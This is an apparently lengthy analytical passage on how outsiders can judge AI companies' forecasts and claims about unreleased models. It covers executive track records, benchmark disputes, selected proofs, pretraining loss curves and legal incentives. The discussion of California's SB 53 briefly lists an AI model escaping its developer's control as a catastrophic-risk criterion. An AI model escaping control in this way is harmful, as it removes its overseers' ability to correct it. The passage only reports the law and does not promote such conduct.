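When Patel raised the subject in early 2026, Amodei repeated that the forecast had come true at Anthropic, which may have been true by then. He also called it "a very weak criterion", because writing 90% of the lines is far from writing all of them, and further still from doing all of a software engineer's work, which includes testing, setting up systems and writing memos. Productivity rose much less than the 90% figure might suggest. Amodei estimated that coding models were speeding up the company's work by 15% to 20% overall, compared with perhaps 5% six months earlier.

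His June 2026 essay describes AI as writing "most of the code at major AI companies". This claim covers more companies than the claims about Anthropic, but it gives no percentage and would be true at 51%.

This case shows that executives can misstate facts they have access to. In October 2025 Amodei gave a number that, on its most natural reading, was about 40 percentage points too high, though his staff could look it up. The error helped both his reputation as a forecaster and his company's image. The case also shows why listeners need to hear more than the first sentence, since someone who heard the whole exchange with Benioff would have come away with roughly the right idea. Greenblatt concluded that Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks deserve little trust without something more official behind them, such as a system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model.

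### How the forecasters scored

One executive's missed forecast doesn't show whether executives in general expect too much. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, compared 18 months of forecasts by different groups with what had happened, and found that most people had underestimated AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main exception, and they were only slightly too optimistic. Todd said that a listener who took a leader's "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have done pretty well.

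Many of Todd's numbers come from LEAP, a panel that regularly collects forecasts about AI from experts, superforecasters and the public. Todd joined it in August 2025, and his own forecasts were generally bolder than the average.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
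| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | most forecasters: 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, at the end of 2025 | most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together, at the end of 2026 | superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI will solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | apparently September 2026 |

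The researchers in the last row had all published at leading conferences. If the September solution holds up, their median answer was off by almost three decades. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He thinks his early forecasts were too low partly because AI progress had sped up in 2024 and he had guessed it would slow somewhat towards its old pace. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

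Todd's scoring has limits. He had a personal interest in the result, because he scored some of his own forecasts and critics had accused his March 2025 article of accepting executives' hype. The questions also overlap, so six misses in the same direction are not six independent pieces of evidence. A single surprise, such as faster training methods, can raise mathematics scores, programming scores and revenue together. Finally, the scoring covers 18 months of rapid progress, when anyone who habitually predicts rapid progress would look accurate.

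Todd's rule for company leaders is a summary made after the fact, and it is generous because it allows a six-month forecast to come true anywhere from on time to a year late. The 90% forecast fits the rule, since it was for six months and Greenblatt's estimate is 9 to 15. The rule is less helpful for distant dates. In March 2025 Anthropic expected powerful AI in about 22 months. Allowing up to three times as long, as Todd does for six-month forecasts, gives a range from January 2027 to September 2030, which few people who follow AI closely would find surprising.

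Epoch AI reviewed a more systematic test, a survey in which 421 people answered the same questions about 2025 around the start of that year. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran the survey and recruited respondents mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Most of those with experience in AI had five years or less. The group was bullish, and half expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

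| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

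These forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks but expected only about half the revenue that the companies reached. Todd's and Epoch AI's findings conflict less than they seem to. Both reviews found that people underestimated revenue. Todd criticizes superforecasters and the public most harshly, while the AI Digest's volunteers were forecasting one year ahead and had chosen to follow a website about AI progress.

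Epoch AI also compared respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The later group was slightly more accurate on the 2025 questions, but the difference was not statistically significant. So good forecasts of next year's test scores don't show that someone is right about the date of AGI, since people can agree on the scores and still disagree about how much further AI has to go.

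### Accuracy and private information

Even if company leaders were nearly right when most others underestimated the pace of progress, their accuracy could have come from bullish assumptions that happened to be correct, rather than from something they had seen in their laboratories. *AI 2027* was written without access to the companies' unreleased models, although its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI until 2024. Todd reports that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed in the scenario. At that rate, something due in six months takes about seven to nine months. By Todd's figures, the scenario was at least as accurate as the executives' forecasts.

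Suppose an executive with inside knowledge would correctly forecast a fast-moving year 70% of the time, and an enthusiast with none would do so 60% of the time. A correct forecast is then only 1.17 times as likely from the informed executive as from the enthusiast. A listener who thought there was a 50% chance that the executive had inside knowledge should raise that to 54% after a correct forecast.

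Amodei's account of his reasoning supports the simpler explanation. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he bases the forecast mainly on more than a decade of published evidence that models improve steadily with computing power. He told Patel that he still held a hypothesis he had written down in 2017, and that progress since their interview three years earlier had gone roughly as he expected. He also mentions private evidence, writing that he could feel the pace from "how even the next few months of models are shaping up", but he had published the 2026 date in October 2024, long before those models existed.

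Greenblatt knew of nobody at Anthropic except Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark who expected powerful AI so soon, although many expected it only somewhat later. The company's researchers see much of the same internal evidence as Amodei, so if they forecast later dates, his date depends at least partly on his own judgment.

Executives with inside knowledge can also be too cautious. In early 2026 Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's annualised revenue, then about $10 billion, had been growing tenfold each year, and he guessed that growth would slow somewhat. Tenfold annual growth would have brought revenue to roughly $50 billion by September. By Todd's account it was around $65 billion, so Amodei had underestimated the growth.

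To tell private information from bullishness, a researcher would have to compare executives with equally bullish outsiders who answered the same questions on the same day. Questions about particular companies would be the most revealing. Suppose executives were off by an average of two points in predicting their own next model's benchmark score and five in predicting a rival's, while the outsiders were off by five on both. The executives' three-point advantage on their own models would be good evidence of private information, because someone who was simply a good judge of AI progress would predict both scores equally well.

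Changes in the forecasts would also help show whether an executive has inside information. An informed executive should revise a date before the public evidence arrives, and should sometimes move it later, because a laboratory also learns early about methods that fail. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that progress had sped up sharply since the summer, almost three months before Anthropic published the scores of its internal models. The timing is consistent with inside information, but he gave no new date, and outsiders could already see that public models were improving quickly.

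The comparison would also need far more forecasts than executives have made. Reliably distinguishing a group that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time would take about 350 independent forecasts from each. Existing records may show that an executive forecasts well, but they are much too short to establish the reason.

### Dates that recede and dates that stay fixed

When an executive repeats a forecast for years, how the date moves is informative even before anyone knows whether the forecast was right. Musk's dates tend to move later. In December 2015 he said Tesla's cars would drive themselves completely in about two years. In April 2019 he said more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. In June 2025 Tesla began carrying passengers in a small number of robotaxis in one city, with an employee in each car.

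He has talked about AGI in much the same way. In 2020 he expected AI to be vastly smarter than people within five years. In April 2024 he thought AI would probably be smarter than the smartest person by the next year, or within two years. In January 2026 he said it might happen by the end of that year, and no later than 2027.

One missed date proves little. But if someone gives a 50% chance of success within two years, and does so five times at two-year intervals, at least one success should follow 97% of the time. Five failures in a row suggest that the speaker's "two years" doesn't mean a 50% chance, and that the phrase doesn't depend much on what the engineers have achieved, since the speaker used it in good years and bad. The next "two years" from the same person then has a likelihood ratio close to 1, even if it turns out to be correct. Musk's forecasts show that he is optimistic and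 wants people to know it, but they reveal very little about what Tesla or xAI has in its laboratories.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, wrote on his blog in 2011 that he expected human-level AI around 2028, and in 2023 he still gave it a 50% chance by that year. He cannot have based the original date on a modern language model, because none existed in 2011.

A forecaster who keeps the same date for years may still have taken new evidence into account. Suppose that in 2011 a forecaster gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2023 and a 50% chance by 2028. If it has not arrived by 2023, the chance of its arriving by 2028 falls to 30 out of the remaining 80, or 37.5%. A forecaster who still says 50% has either seen encouraging evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.7, or simply prefers to stay consistent. In Legg's case, public progress in AI between 2011 and 2023 was more than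 enough to justify the adjustment, so an outsider has no reason to suppose that DeepMind was hiding something better.

It is easier to hold a speaker to a fixed date, because the date eventually arrives. A change to a fixed date is also more noticeable. If Legg moved his date to 2035, listeners would have good reason to ask what he had seen, whereas another two-year delay from Musk would not be surprising. Hassabis fits neither pattern, because his dates have recently moved closer. Amodei's forecast has moved later, but so far by less than the time that has passed. The midpoint of his range was about 22 months away in March 2025 and about 18 months away in June 2026. If he still puts powerful AI a year or two away in the summer of 2027, his dates will have started to slip the way Musk's have.

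## Claims about unreleased models that outsiders can check

Outsiders can check some claims about an unreleased model within days, whereas forecasts take months or years to score. A checkable claim comes with something outsiders can test, such as a proof or access to the model. The table ranks four forms of checkable claim from strongest to weakest.

| Form | What outsiders can establish | What they have to take on trust |
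|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof | The theorem is true | What found the proof, after how many attempts and at what cost |
| Hidden test that others run | The score of the version they tested | That customers will get the same version |
| Test that the company runs itself | Little until the model's release | The setup, the number of runs, and whether the model had seen similar problems |
| Demonstration | At best, that the model did something once | The choice of example, and any rehearsal or editing |

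A demonstration can be weak evidence of what an unreleased model can do. In December 2023, two months before releasing its Gemini Ultra model, Google published a promotional video in which Gemini seemed to chat aloud about a duck while someone drew it. Google then told Bloomberg that its staff had given the model still frames and typed prompts. The model could recognise a duck, but the video was no evidence that it could hold the spoken conversation it appeared to show.

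### The o3 preview

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024, four months before releasing it, and gave its scores on two tests whose problems are hidden. OpenAI reported that o3 solved 25.2% of the problems on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics test, compared with about 2% for earlier models. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power.

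The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzle test, verified those scores itself. OpenAI ran FrontierMath on its own and had also paid for the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the funding became public only on the day of the announcement. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that the institute had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the arrangement, and that many of the contributing mathematicians had not known about it. OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions.

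Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s o3* that Epoch AI published its own test of the released o3 on 18 April 2025. Gülen (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* that the model scored about 10%.

OpenAI's and Epoch AI's tests of o3 differed in several ways. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch AI's remark that OpenAI might have used an older set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290. The ARC Prize Foundation said that the public o3 was "a different model" from the one it had tested in December, and that every released version used less computing power. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use. On the foundation's own test, o3's score fell from 75.7% for the preview to 53% for the released model at its medium setting.

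The released product's lower FrontierMath score therefore doesn't show that the 25% OpenAI announced was false. OpenAI probably did have a system this good, at great expense, since an outside tester had also found the preview stronger than the product. But anyone who read the announcement as a promise about the product would have been badly disappointed.

Even an honest score on a hidden test can be hard to interpret. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that people who can't see the problems can't tell whether a higher score means that the model is reasoning more deeply or that many of the problems turned out to need few ideas. According to the post, the only remedy is to wait for the next model's release and try a few problems on it.

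### The Olympiad and Erdős claims of 2025

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased model had achieved a gold-medal score on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The Olympiad, a contest for talented school pupils, sets six problems worth seven points each. OpenAI announced on 19 July that its experimental model had solved five, scoring 35 points out of 42. Three former medallists had graded the answers for OpenAI, which also published the proofs. Google DeepMind announced the same score on 21 July for a version of its Gemini Deep Think model. The Olympiad's own coordinators had graded that model's answers.

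Any mathematician could read the published proofs, so it mattered less who had graded them. The conditions under which the AI had produced them were harder to check. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that a human team's score would change greatly if its leader gave the students days instead of hours, let them work together, or submitted only the best of many attempts. He declined to comment on AI results whose method the company had not disclosed before the competition.

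Still, outsiders could compare public models with the unreleased ones. The website MathArena gave the same problems to the best public models, and the top scorer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned 13 points, too few for a bronze medal. OpenAI said it would not release a model as good at mathematics as its unreleased one for several months. In August Google gave subscribers a faster Deep Think that reached only bronze level in the company's tests, and reserved the gold-medal version for a small group of mathematicians. The companies' private lead in this skill lasted about four months, until the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model by the end of November that scored at gold level on the same problems and that anyone could download.

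In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left hundreds of unsolved problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site listed a problem as open if he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. Weil deleted the post.

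GPT-5 had already been released, so the episode provides no evidence about unreleased models. But it shows why a specific claim is more useful than a vague one. Weil had given a number and a list, so one specialist could quickly compare them with the published literature. If he had written that GPT-5 was transforming mathematics, nobody could have proved him wrong.

### Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic published detailed test results for Claude Mythos, a model it had given only to selected organisations. The most striking results were about finding and exploiting software flaws. In one test, Anthropic asked its models to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mythos fully succeeded in 72% of attempts, compared with about 1% for the earlier Opus 4.6.

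Critics who read the details found the 72% figure less impressive. Anthropic had tested Mythos on a stand-in for Firefox that lacked some of the browser's important defences, and nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws, which Firefox's developers had since fixed. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos fully succeeded only 4.4% of the time. Anthropic had published both figures, but people repeated the larger one.

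Critics also noted that much smaller open models could find many of the flaws Anthropic had advertised. But those models had an easier task, because the testers showed them the relevant piece of code, while Mythos had searched whole programs. Another objection was that Anthropic had an upcoming public offering and gained from describing a model that few people could try.

Outside tests supported the central claim. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, though the network had no active defenders. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, then announced that one release of the browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos had found. Opus 4.6 had found 22 in an earlier collaboration. The two searches were not equally thorough, so Mythos was not necessarily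 12 times better at finding vulnerabilities, but Mozilla had no reason to invent flaws in its own product.

Outsiders in spring 2026 could therefore conclude that Mythos was a real advance in computer security, but that the 72% figure was a poor measure of its size. They could not tell from the tests whether Anthropic's progress had sped up. Mythos seems to have cost about five times as much to run as its predecessor, so the company may have reached this level of capability early by building a bigger model, and it could not keep increasing model size at that rate.

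### Proofs from unreleased models

Seven months after Weil's post, OpenAI solved an Erdős problem that really was open. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) says the company found the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model.

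On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with an unreleased version of Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, after several independent checks. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein later confirmed both this proof and a 76,000-line version.

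Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but people still have to check that this statement means the same as the original conjecture. That was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean's standard mathematical library already contained a short definition of it. It takes more work for specialised problems like the 372 on which OpenAI released results on 6 October, 42% of them with a complete Lean proof. When Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release in *On mass-produced math* four days later, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

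Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show who wrote it. In principle, a company could secretly hire brilliant mathematicians and credit their work to a model. That is implausible for the 2026 results, because a team of people could not have written so many papers so quickly. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company began training its new internal model on 28 August and had published 722 papers within six weeks.

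These proofs are much better evidence than an executive's remark that a model is astonishing. They show that, by the date of publication, the company had a system that could do at least this much, with whatever help it received.

### Choosing which successes to publish

OpenAI described the ten results it published on 1 August as "a selection". The pseudonymous Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated a rumour that the team had tried about 500 problems to get them, which would be a success rate of about 2%. The rumour may be wrong, and it doesn't affect whether the proofs are valid, but a model that solves ten problems out of 500 is much weaker than one that solves ten out of 12.

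Suppose an outsider thinks a company's unreleased model is equally likely to solve 2% or 20% of hard problems. The company tests the model on 500 of them and publishes ten solutions if the model solves at least that many.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Problems it can expect to solve | 10 | 100 |
| Chance of having at least ten solutions | 54% | almost 100% |
| Solutions the company publishes | 10 | 10 |

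The ten solutions are only about 1.85 times as likely to appear if the model is strong as if it isn't, so they should raise the outsider's belief that it is strong from 50% to 65%.

Now suppose independent mathematicians choose 20 problems in advance, and the company must report every result. The model solves four. A strong model would solve exactly four 22% of the time, and a weak one about 0.06% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 390, which raises the outsider's belief from 50% to 99.7%. The four solutions are far more informative than the ten because the outsider also knows about the 16 failures.

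The example treats all the problems as equally hard, which understates the value of a single extraordinary result as evidence. If a weak model has a one-in-a-million chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis, 500 attempts raise that to only 0.05%. Selection is a bigger concern with long lists of lesser results, where outsiders don't know how hard each problem was for a machine.

Companies can also pick favorable results within a single test by running a model several times and counting its best answer. In 2024, earlier models solved about 2% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt, but about 6% when testers gave them eight attempts and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Both figures are accurate, but readers need to know which one a company is reporting.

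The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has nine members, including Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of them about an advisory board, and they decided to set up an independent group instead, according to AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), AGMAI asks companies that release many mathematical results at once to state how they chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty their models tried and failed to solve. For each result, it asks for the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and an estimate of the cost. It also asks companies not to use mathematical results as marketing.

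OpenAI met some of these requests in October. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised statistics on attempted problems, and Leech and colleagues report that the 372 results came from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. OpenAI had reported a 45% success rate with an announcement a few weeks earlier. Success rates depend heavily on which problems are on the list, so the fall from 45% to 9% doesn't mean that the model got worse.

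### Human help, reliability, cost and breadth

A list of failures still would not show how much people contributed. Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge, who guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A model that needs an expert to guide its approach is less capable than one that needs only the question. OpenAI published its prompts for ten of the 372 results, so outsiders cannot tell whether its staff suggested methods for the rest.

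Errors matter less in mathematics than in most work. Leech and colleagues counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 that needed repairs, which they considered normal for research at this level. A model that fails nine times in ten is very useful if a computer can throw out the failures. The same model would be bad at legal work or office management, because many of its mistakes would cause damage before anyone noticed them.

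OpenAI said each result took, on average, about three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro computing, its most expensive service. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this to between $100 and $1,000, which covers only the successful attempts. If each failed attempt cost as much, the company spent about 11 times as much per result, or roughly $1,100 to $11,000, which is still cheap for a research paper.

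The average may not apply to the best results. One of the October papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had never before ruled out zeros in a strip of this kind. OpenAI said that this proof had not come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues took to mean that it had used far more computing. A reader who applied the average to this theorem would overestimate what the model can do in three hours.

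Proofs also don't show how well a model does work that no computer can check. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark based on faults in real software. Since passing tests did not guarantee acceptable work in programming, outsiders should be careful about inferring from the 2026 proofs that the same models could run a company's research or replace its staff.

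### The pretraining loss record

A company can partly avoid the problem of selection by publishing the same measurement for all its main models, good and bad. OpenAI came close to this on 22 November 2026, when it published the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 and of an unreleased one, giving readers a trend across models instead of a single achievement such as a proof.

Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* how researchers calculate the loss. They give a model text it has not seen, look up the probability it assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word) that came next, and average the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. OpenAI's loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra therefore corresponds to a typical probability of about 47% for the correct token, and its unreleased model's loss of 0.732 corresponds to about 48%.

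The unreleased model's loss is only 0.029 lower than Astra's, but losses fall slowly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A drop of 0.029 would have taken about 16 months at the old rate but takes little more than two at the new one.

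The figure of 7.1 depends on how the analyst draws the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss OpenAI reported barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If OpenAI had wanted only to impress, it would probably have left those years out, although they also make the recent fall in loss look steeper. Pachocki (2026) admits in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, and says the company published them because the industry urgently needs shared safety measures.

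OpenAI ran the test itself on text from its private code, so outsiders still cannot repeat the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens, which would make older and newer losses hard to compare. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of text.

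Even if the measurements are right, the break in early 2026 has a fairly ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that the break matches what people already knew about OpenAI. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model code-named Spud, which Brockman described as two years of research coming together. On this account, the fast fall mostly reflects OpenAI catching up, and it should slow once the company has used up the backlog.

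Anthropic's loss curve gives this explanation some support. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different texts, so outsiders can't compare the numbers directly.

The faster fall in loss also doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are becoming more capable seven times as fast. METR found no matching break in the trend of two capability indexes, its own and Epoch AI's. Three METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use a longer written answer to work through a problem, a skill that can raise test scores with little change in loss.

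## Statements that are costly if false, or that hurt the speaker

Executives usually offer no proof, test scores or loss curves for what they say about unreleased models. Outsiders can still ask what the speaker would lose if a statement were false. Some false claims can lead to lawsuits, fines or prosecution, and some true ones damage the speaker's own company.

### When a cost makes a claim credible

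The economist Michael Spence explained how a cost can carry information in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his example, employers cannot tell productive applicants, who are worth 2 to them, from unproductive ones, who are worth 1. Education teaches nothing useful, but each unit of it costs an unproductive worker 1 in effort and a productive worker 0.5.

Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. That education costs a productive worker 0.75 and an unproductive worker 1.5. Since it raises pay by 1, only the productive worker gets it, and employers can tell the two apart by their education.

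The same reasoning applies to a company that says it has a very strong unreleased model. Suppose that being believed is worth $10 billion to it. What listeners learn depends on what the claim costs a company that has the model and one that does not:

| Cost with the model | Cost without it | Who makes the claim | What listeners learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 billion | both companies | nothing |
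| $12 billion | $12 billion | neither company | nothing |
| $1 billion | $15 billion | only the company with the model | that it has the model |

The cost of a false claim has to be higher for the company without the model, and for that company it has to exceed the gain from making the claim. The chance of getting caught matters as much as the size of the penalty. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that a liar pays the $15 billion, the expected cost is $1.5 billion, and both companies will make the claim.

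### What companies may tell investors

US law forbids companies, both private and listed, to deceive people who buy their shares. An executive's legal risk depends heavily on the wording of the statement. The examples below are invented.

| Kind of statement | Example | Legal risk if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Specific claim about the present | "Our internal model did a month of research without help" | High, if it mattered to investors and the speaker knew it was false or was reckless |
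| Vague praise, which lawyers call puffery | "Our new model is astonishing" | Almost none, because courts assume that no reasonable investor relies on it |
| Forecast | "We expect to have AGI by 2028" | Low for a listed company that adds meaningful warnings, or whose speaker did not know the forecast was false |

In April 2025 US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. He allegedly told them that Nate's AI completed online purchases without human help, when contractors were completing them by hand. Prosecutors said the actual automation rate was effectively zero. They could bring the case because Saniger had made a claim about what the app already did, and someone could check it by counting the purchases the app completed on its own.

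Nobody could bring a similar case over Altman's statement that "we are confident we know how to build AGI". The US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about share offerings, that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead investors if the speaker leaves out facts that undermine it. Altman's statement would therefore have been legally risky if he had not really been confident, or if he had been raising money while concealing tests in which OpenAI's method had failed.

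The statutory protection for forecasts does not cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering. Investors can also sue over a materially false statement in the registration statement, which a company files to sell its shares, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic had filed its registration statement by 27 October 2026. A precise claim in that document about an internal model would deserve more belief than the same claim on a podcast.

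The threat of lawsuits makes securities filings more credible mainly when they report good news. Investors who lose money sue over exaggeration, so lawyers fill the filings with warnings, and a company runs little risk by understating what its technology can do. Listing risks in a registration statement is therefore not much of an admission.

Penalties can also be too small to deter a very rich speaker. In August 2018 Musk wrote on Twitter that he was considering taking Tesla private and had "funding secured". The Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces these laws, said he had not secured the funding. Musk and Tesla paid $20 million each to settle, and Musk gave up the chairmanship for at least three years. A jury later cleared him in a separate suit by investors.

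Executives face the most legal risk when they make specific claims about the present, so they have a good reason to stick to praise and forecasts, from which outsiders learn the least. An executive who gives investors a precise figure for what a model can do now takes a risk that most other executives avoid.

### Consumer protection and California's SB 53

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims that deceive consumers without proving intent. In April 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the detector was right only 53% of the time on general text. For a first offence, the FTC usually orders the company to stop and can fine it only if it disobeys. The law is also poorly suited to claims about internal models, which consumers can't buy.

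CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month Axios reported that the agency was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. Officials who hold a company's internal documents can compare them with its executives' public statements, so a false assurance about safety is now riskier than it was in 2025. Claims about being close to AGI are much less risky, because the FTC would first have to establish what the executive meant by AGI. The inquiry does not show that either company deceived anyone.

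California's SB 53 deals directly with what AI companies say about danger. The law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, forbids developers of frontier models to make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from those models, or about how they manage it. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

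- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

An executive would not break this law by falsely saying "we are close to AGI," but would probably break it by saying that an internal model could not help anyone make a biological weapon when tests had shown that it could. The ban covers exaggerating a risk as well as understating it, so in principle a company could also break the law by inventing a danger to make its model sound powerful.

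The penalty is small, at most $1 million per violation, which is about 0.001% of what Anthropic raised in its public offering. Only California's attorney general can seek it, and only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million. They also added an exception for good-faith statements that are reasonable under the circumstances.

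SB 53 may do more by making lies easier to discover. It bars companies from retaliating when employees responsible for handling serious safety risks report violations to the authorities. A company may remove trade secrets and security details from the documents it has to publish, but it must say what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

The law also has a gap that has become more important. It counts a model as "frontier" only if training it took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. By Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer, and backslashN reports that Anthropic's figure also includes the later stages of training. A false statement about the risk from one of those models alone would therefore seem to fall outside the ban, even if the model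 was among the best in the world.

### The antitrust suit

Executives can also face legal costs for statements that are true. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. The subscribers alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. US antitrust law lets successful plaintiffs recover three times their losses.

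The legal risk does little to show who is sincere, however. Companies that actually coordinated a slowdown would face more of it than companies whose leaders praised the idea and carried on as before. Spence's condition requires the opposite, that the risk be lower for those who mean what they say.

Amodei's second call for limits, in November, is slightly better evidence of sincerity than his first, because by then he knew that such calls could lead to a lawsuit. But he was asking for legislation, which is safer than a private agreement among rivals. Outsiders can't learn much from either call about what Anthropic's internal models can do.

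### The AGI clause

Under its contract with OpenAI, Microsoft could lose access to OpenAI's models once OpenAI declared AGI, which shows how much depends on who checks a claim. Willison traces the arrangement to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for its research. Microsoft reportedly feared that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely (Fortune, 2025).

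Declaring AGI would have freed OpenAI from obligations to Microsoft, its largest backer, whether or not the claim was true, so the declaration would have been poor evidence of AGI. OpenAI presumably held back because it needed Microsoft's money and computing power and risked a lawsuit.

Musk tried to use the same clause in February 2024. He sued OpenAI and asked a court to find that GPT-4, its best public model at the time, was already AGI and so outside Microsoft's licence. He was a competitor making a legal argument, and few people who had used GPT-4 would have agreed that it was AGI.

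In October 2025 the companies changed who decided and what followed:

| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 to April 2026 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided whether OpenAI had reached AGI | OpenAI | OpenAI, subject to verification by independent experts | nobody, as far as the published terms show |
| Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models | ended at AGI | until 2032, including models after AGI | until 2032, no longer exclusive |
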